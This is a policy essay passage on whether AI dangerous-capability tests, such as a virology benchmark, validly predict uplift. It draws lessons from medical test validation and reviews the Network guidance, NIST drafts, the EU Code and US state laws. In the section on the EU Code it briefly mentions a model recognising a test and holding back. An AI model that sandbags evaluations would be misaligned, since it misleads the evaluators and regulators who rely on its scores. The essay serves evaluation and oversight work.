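A clinically valid test may still not help anyone. The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening randomly assigned more than 200,000 women to yearly screening or none. One screened group had blood tests that tracked the protein CA-125 over time, with further scans if the results looked suspicious. Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues reported in 2021, after a typical follow-up of 16 years, that this screening had found more cancers at an early stage. The laboratories had measured CA-125 well, and the results were informative about cancer, but about 0.6% of women died of ovarian cancer in both the screened and unscreened groups.

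In the US, different bodies look at these three properties. Inspectors or approved accreditation bodies check clinical laboratories' analytical performance under federal rules known as CLIA, which don't require evidence of clinical validity. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers clinical validity when it reviews test kits that manufacturers want to sell. It has cleared CA-125 kits for monitoring women who already have ovarian cancer, a much narrower use than screening. Clinical utility is mostly a matter for insurers and the expert panels that write guidelines. One such panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, recommends against ovarian cancer screening for women who have no symptoms and no known high-risk hereditary syndrome.

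This arrangement leaves a gap for tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, which the FDA has generally not reviewed. The agency issued a rule in 2024 to bring them under its supervision, but a federal court struck the rule down in March 2025 and the agency withdrew it that September. New York State reviews the clinical validity of many such tests, but a certified laboratory elsewhere can often sell one without any federal body checking what its results mean for patients. The closest equivalent in AI would be a virology test that an AI laboratory wrote for itself.

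Medical accreditation therefore hasn't reliably caught clinically invalid tests, and in the US it wasn't designed to. In medicine, unlike in forensic science, a doctor who knows the vocabulary can tell from a laboratory's certificate which question remains open.

### Digital measures and biomarkers

Software has made this division of work more complicated, because a wearable device may turn raw signals into a health measure by a calculation that users can't see. Goldsack and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, proposed a framework for such devices. For a wristband that reports walking speed, it would work like this:

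- In verification, the manufacturer checks on a test bench that the sensor records movement accurately.
- In analytical validation, engineers and clinical researchers check that the software calculates people's walking speed correctly, for example by comparing it with a timed walk.
- In clinical validation, the organisation running a clinical trial checks that walking speed reflects or predicts something about the health of a particular group of patients.

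The framework would fit the virology test fairly well. Verification would cover the software that runs the questions and records the answers. Analytical validation would show that the score reflects how well the model answers such questions, and the equivalent of clinical validation would show that the score predicts uplift. A laboratory that had completed only the first two parts could say so in terms a medical regulator would recognise.

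The FDA applies a similar idea to biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a biological process or of a response to treatment. Drug developers can ask it to qualify a biomarker for a stated context of use, and if it agrees, any developer can rely on the biomarker for that purpose without having to justify it again. For example, the FDA has qualified total kidney volume for choosing patients for trials in one inherited kidney disease, because patients with larger kidneys are more likely to get worse quickly. That qualification doesn't extend to every trial or every disease. It also covers the biomarker and not the particular method of measuring it, so developers still have to show that their measurements are sound. The FDA's process is probably the best existing model for a separate review of AI tests, because each approval names a use and many laboratories can share the evidence.

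The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why the use of a measurement matters. Doctors can count irregular heartbeats accurately, and people who have many of them after a heart attack are more likely to die. Many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The trial tested two of these drugs in patients whose irregular beats had already been shown to decrease on them. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The count was a good sign of danger in untreated patients, but lowering it with these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

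A developer that lowers a model's score by changing its training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, could make the same mistake by assuming the model has become less dangerous.

### Known answers and patient outcomes

Forensic researchers can usually create samples with a known source. To study firearms examiners, they fire guns and record which bullet came from which gun. Medical researchers often have to wait, but they can eventually find out which patients became ill or died. These answers allowed researchers in both fields to expose weak methods.

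Uplift trials provide such answers only for harmless stand-ins, so extending the results to weapons has to rest on argument. Forensic researchers extrapolate less when they apply results from bullets fired on a test range to bullets from a crime scene.

AI laboratories also have less time to validate a test than medical researchers do. The ovarian screening trial began recruiting in 2001 and reported its final results on deaths 20 years later, but the CA-125 molecule had not changed in that time. An AI laboratory that waited even two years for an outcome would probably be validating its test on models that few people still used.

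AI evaluators can copy a model and run it on thousands of questions under controlled conditions, whereas a firearms examiner gets tired, knows that a study is under way and can judge only so many bullets. This makes the equivalent of validity as applied much easier to study for an AI test. It helps little with foundational validity, because studying that requires novices, whom the evaluator can't copy.

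## Do current standards and laws for AI evaluators require construct evidence?

Most American crime laboratories had accreditation before anyone ran a suitable study of firearms examiners. Governments are still writing the rules for AI evaluators, so they could ask for evidence about the method first. So far, voluntary technical guidance recommends some of this evidence, but the laws that bind companies or evaluators barely mention it.

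The earlier example described a narrow validation file, which covers only the score itself, and a broad one, which includes uplift trials. If a laboratory could satisfy a rule with the narrow file, that rule doesn't require the evidence the regulator needs.

### Guidance for evaluators

The most detailed guidance is *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic marking, which could include the virology test.

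An evaluator should start with the reason for testing, such as assessing how far people could misuse a model for cyberattacks. The evaluator should then define the construct precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any components separately. After that, the evaluator should explain why the tasks and scoring fit the definition and how the test relates to real applications. The evaluator should also compare the test with similar ones and discuss its weaknesses as a measure of the construct.

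Most of this would count as content evidence, and the comparison with similar tests might provide some convergent evidence. A laboratory couldn't use the narrow file unchanged, because it contains no argument that the questions are relevant to anything, but the laboratory could add a few pages of expert argument without measuring uplift. It could also pick a less ambitious construct. The Network's example is a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions, which is very close to the share of such questions that the model gets right.

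The Network also asks evaluators to record how a test relates to their objective. If the test measures the construct directly, they should check its coverage and question format. If the relation is only conceptual, they should build a case for it from expert knowledge and accounts of how someone might cause harm. The document also mentions tests meant to predict an outcome, which is how the regulator wants to use the virology score, but gives no advice on what evidence this use needs.

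That gap follows from the document's scope, which excludes uplift studies and the interpretation of results. For uplift studies, it refers readers to guidance from the research organisation RAND. Excluding interpretation matters just as much, because Kane's extrapolation from a score to real performance is a form of interpretation. An evaluator could therefore follow every step in the document and still know nothing about uplift. The Network recommends using automated tests alongside other methods and may cover some of the excluded subjects later.

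The advice on running a test is much more specific. Evaluators should report standard errors or intervals, have the model attempt each question several times, and compare automatic marking with human marking on a representative sample. They should also use 70–80% of the questions to find the best prompts and settings, and keep the other 20–30% for the final result. Otherwise they might tune the prompts to the same questions they use for the final result.

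This way of improving elicitation makes a short test less precise. Only 60 to 90 of the 300 virology questions would count towards the score, so the 95% interval around a score of 60% would widen from about 5.5 points either way to between 10 and 12. In the invented example where true ability had a correlation of 0.6 with uplift, the observed correlation would fall from 0.54 to between 0.40 and 0.44. Better elicitation could still be worth the lost precision, since poor elicitation can hide most of what a model can do, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo and buffer overflows. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions could keep a larger share for the final score.

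### NIST's drafts

Much of the Network's advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026, took comments until 31 March and does not appear to have issued a final version. Its practices are voluntary, and according to a comment from researchers at Princeton University, the first two are to define the evaluation's objectives and to select benchmarks that meet them. A laboratory whose objective was to report the share of correct answers could easily follow both. The researchers wanted NIST to make the reliability of AI systems a separate objective, because they think accuracy alone is not enough. But measuring reliability as well as accuracy wouldn't show what either one predicts.

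NIST has already published its report on statistical uncertainty in benchmark results, so its guidance on precision is further along than its guidance on choosing a benchmark. Its own staff put construct validity first among the open questions in AI measurement, but rules for calculating an uncertainty interval are easier to write.

A second draft is closer to the fit-for-purpose view. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation puts an AI system through a set of "events", which produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. The framework is meant for assessing real-world outcomes, so an uplift trial would fit well as one of the events. But the organisation chooses the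 objectives, and an AI company could choose narrow ones. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026 and asked, among other things, how people define verification and validation, so the vocabulary of future American guidance is unsettled.

### External validity in the EU's Code

The European Union comes closest to a rule about validity that has some legal force. According to the Network, companies that follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must show that their model evaluations are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. This requirement is in Appendix 3 of the Code's chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies.

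Internal validity usually means that a result has the cause the evaluator thinks it has. A virology score would lack it if the model had found leaked answers. Reproducibility means that another team could get the same result. The narrow file could cover both if the laboratory also checked for leaks. External validity is harder to cover, because the results have to hold under real-world conditions as well as test conditions.

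How much harder this is depends on what counts as the result. If the result is "the model answers 60% of questions like these", the laboratory has to show that the model would do about as well when ordinary users asked the questions. A result from a model that recognised the test and held back would not meet this requirement, but the laboratory could check for that without running a laboratory study with novices. If the result is "the model gives novices no meaningful help", the laboratory needs evidence about what novices do. The Network treats construct validity and external validity as related but separate, and only external validity is in the Code's list of three. The Code could therefore require the broad file, but only if the AI Office insists on examining the claim a company bases on its score as well as the score itself.

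### A duty to hire an auditor

In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside scrutiny. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers of the largest models will have to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

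The act's definition of catastrophic risk is close to uplift. It covers a model that materially contributes to mass casualties by providing "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, which is similar to comparing against the internet-only group in an uplift trial. However, expert-level assistance may not be much use to a novice, as Amazon's results for chemical attack plans suggest.

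The audit provisions don't require evidence that a company's tests measure this risk. The company has to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it defines and assesses the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and then comply with it. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Suppose the company commits in its framework to run the virology test and add safeguards to any model that scores above 50%. An auditor could confirm that it did so and complete the audit even if scores had no relation to uplift.

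The company therefore writes the intended use, as it often would under ISO/IEC 17025, and it could choose a demanding one. Its framework has to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, so the company might promise to follow the Network's guidance. The auditor would then have to check whether it had kept that promise, and the voluntary guidance would become binding on that company. Another company could promise much less and get an equally clean audit report.

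The Illinois act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that cited a low virology score as proof of safety might conceivably break this rule. But the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. As long as experts disagree about what such scores show, it would be hard to prove that a company's reading was unreasonable.

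NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected to the bill, arguing that the auditing infrastructure it relies on doesn't exist. The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and NetChoice said that companies and auditors couldn't feasibly meet this requirement by 2028. Its members would rather not have the audits, and the objection seems overstated for what the act requires, because auditors have long experience of checking whether a company followed its own procedures. The objection would be much stronger if the act required auditors to judge whether a test predicts uplift, since there are no generally accepted standards for that.

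### Approval for evaluators

California and Connecticut have each set up a system for approving independent verification organisations, but neither requires companies to hire one.

California's SB 813 became law in September 2026. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approval. Applicants will have to list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, an applicant's technical staff, its independence, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it assesses risks and identifies "the metrics and methodologies that form the basis for that assessment". Identifying a method is much easier than validating it, so a laboratory could meet this wording by naming the virology test and attaching the narrow file.

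The agency could still require more when it writes the criteria, for example by asking each applicant to state what claim each benchmark supports and what evidence connects the two. But the act requires it to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, which may lead it to focus on checking procedures. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but nothing guarantees a place for anyone who knows about testing or measurement. No company has to use an approved evaluator. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive.

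Connecticut's wording on methods is the most demanding of the three. Under section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five organisations for a pilot programme that ends in March 2031. For each risk, an applicant must propose a definition of the acceptable level, metrics for judging whether that level leads to good outcomes, target values for those metrics and the data behind the targets. It must also explain how it will keep checking that approved models meet the metrics. An applicant that offered only the share of correct virology answers would have trouble explaining what outcome the score represented, so the department would have good grounds to reject the application.

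Other parts of the pilot are also close to fit-for-purpose validation. The organisation needs a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, setting or intended use. A company can use its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for a harm within the scope the state approved. The department may withdraw approval if verification is "ineffective or misleading", or if an approved model causes the kind of harm the programme was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the methods.

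This last rule provides a form of criterion evidence, because it compares verification with what later happens. It could work well for common harms, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. It would be nearly useless for weapons, because a dangerous model might never lead to an attack, and if it did, the warning would come too late. The department must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only about 15 months after it begins. The applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, which officials at a consumer protection agency may find hard to challenge when the subject is virology.

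### Other bills

Kalkar and colleagues compared American laws and bills as of October 2026. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether to use independent verification organisations. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence for organisations with sufficiently rigorous methods, but somebody would still have to decide what "sufficiently rigorous" means. The state could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. None of the enacted laws has an equivalent rule, although obsolescence is a likely way for a dangerous capability test to fail.

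Two federal proposals would greatly broaden the duty to undergo evaluation. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license organisations to audit leading models twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department, and would have the Center develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and members of Congress were still revising their proposals.

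The Center would be a natural body to ask for construct evidence, and its standards could include it. But the June draft would protect auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. An auditor who honestly relied on a test that measured the wrong thing would not be liable, and so would have less reason to pay for trials that might reveal the problem. This protection may be necessary to get anyone to do the work, but a licensing body could then be the only one with the power to make auditors use better methods.

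Legislators have a reasonable excuse for not requiring proof that a test predicts uplift, but it doesn't extend to disclosure. A law that demanded such proof by 2028 might leave evaluators with no test they could use. Companies could also satisfy the law with weak evidence and then claim that the state had accepted it. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal that evaluators state when no validated method exists would be feasible now, but the audit and verification provisions in Illinois, California and Connecticut don't include it.

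### What AI Assurance Levels grade

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies. The levels grade how confident people can be in an auditor's findings, which depends on how much the auditor could see and how much they had to take on trust. An audit's level may not tell a regulator how far to trust the test itself.

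At the first level, the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more non-public information and look at the risks of the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for leading AI companies in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

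A high level therefore protects mainly against a dishonest or secretive company. Suppose a company ran the virology test honestly, gave auditors every record and reported 30%. Its audit could reach the highest level, and the score might still be a poor guide to whether the model helps novices. Greater access doesn't solve this problem by itself. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could find out how a company trained its model and whether the model had seen the test questions, which would help them interpret a score, but they would still need trials to learn how much the model helps novices.

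Brundage and colleagues deal with validity separately. They want auditors to safeguard construct validity and ecological validity, which means that test conditions resemble real use. Auditors should be able to choose their own metrics instead of only checking the company's. Each finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds, which would address much of the problem of new models. They also recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors. These are proposals, and the four levels would not show whether the auditor had succeeded in safeguarding validity. Regulators who adopt the levels should therefore put the method's status next to the grade, or people may read "level 4" as a verdict on the test.

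### Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025

The audit and verification provisions in Illinois, California and Connecticut don't mention ISO/IEC 17025, so an evaluator could work under any of them without this accreditation. It is unclear whether any laboratory holds it for a dangerous capability test, but such a laboratory would be unusual, since Kalkar and colleagues describe accreditation for AI evaluation as nascent.

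If a laboratory did apply, its assessors would find little in the guidance to help them judge construct evidence. They could compare a standard deviation of 1.5 points with a limit of 1.5 points, but neither the Network nor any of the three state laws sets a minimum correlation with uplift or a maximum miss rate. The assessors could therefore check only that the laboratory had written something about the construct. The table summarises what each document requires.

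| Document | Precision | Construct | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's best practice (voluntary) | Intervals, repeated attempts and a human check of automatic marking | A definition, an argument that the test fits it, and its limitations; no uplift trial | Nobody |
| NIST AI 800-2 (voluntary draft) | Practices for analysing and reporting results | Benchmarks that meet the evaluator's objectives | Nobody |
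| EU Code, Appendix 3 (binding through the AI Act only for companies that rely on it) | Reproducibility | External validity, which might include evidence about uplift | The EU's AI Office |
| Illinois SB 315 (mandatory audits from 2028) | Nothing specific | Nothing, unless the company's own framework includes it | An auditor whom the company hires |
| California SB 813 (voluntary approval) | Nothing specific yet | The evaluator identifies its metrics and methods | Government Operations Agency |
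| Connecticut HB 5222 (voluntary pilot) | Measurable metrics with target values | A link between the metrics and outcomes | Department of Consumer Protection |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposal) | Reproducible procedures where feasible | Auditors safeguard construct validity, but the assurance levels don't grade it | A proposed body to oversee auditors |
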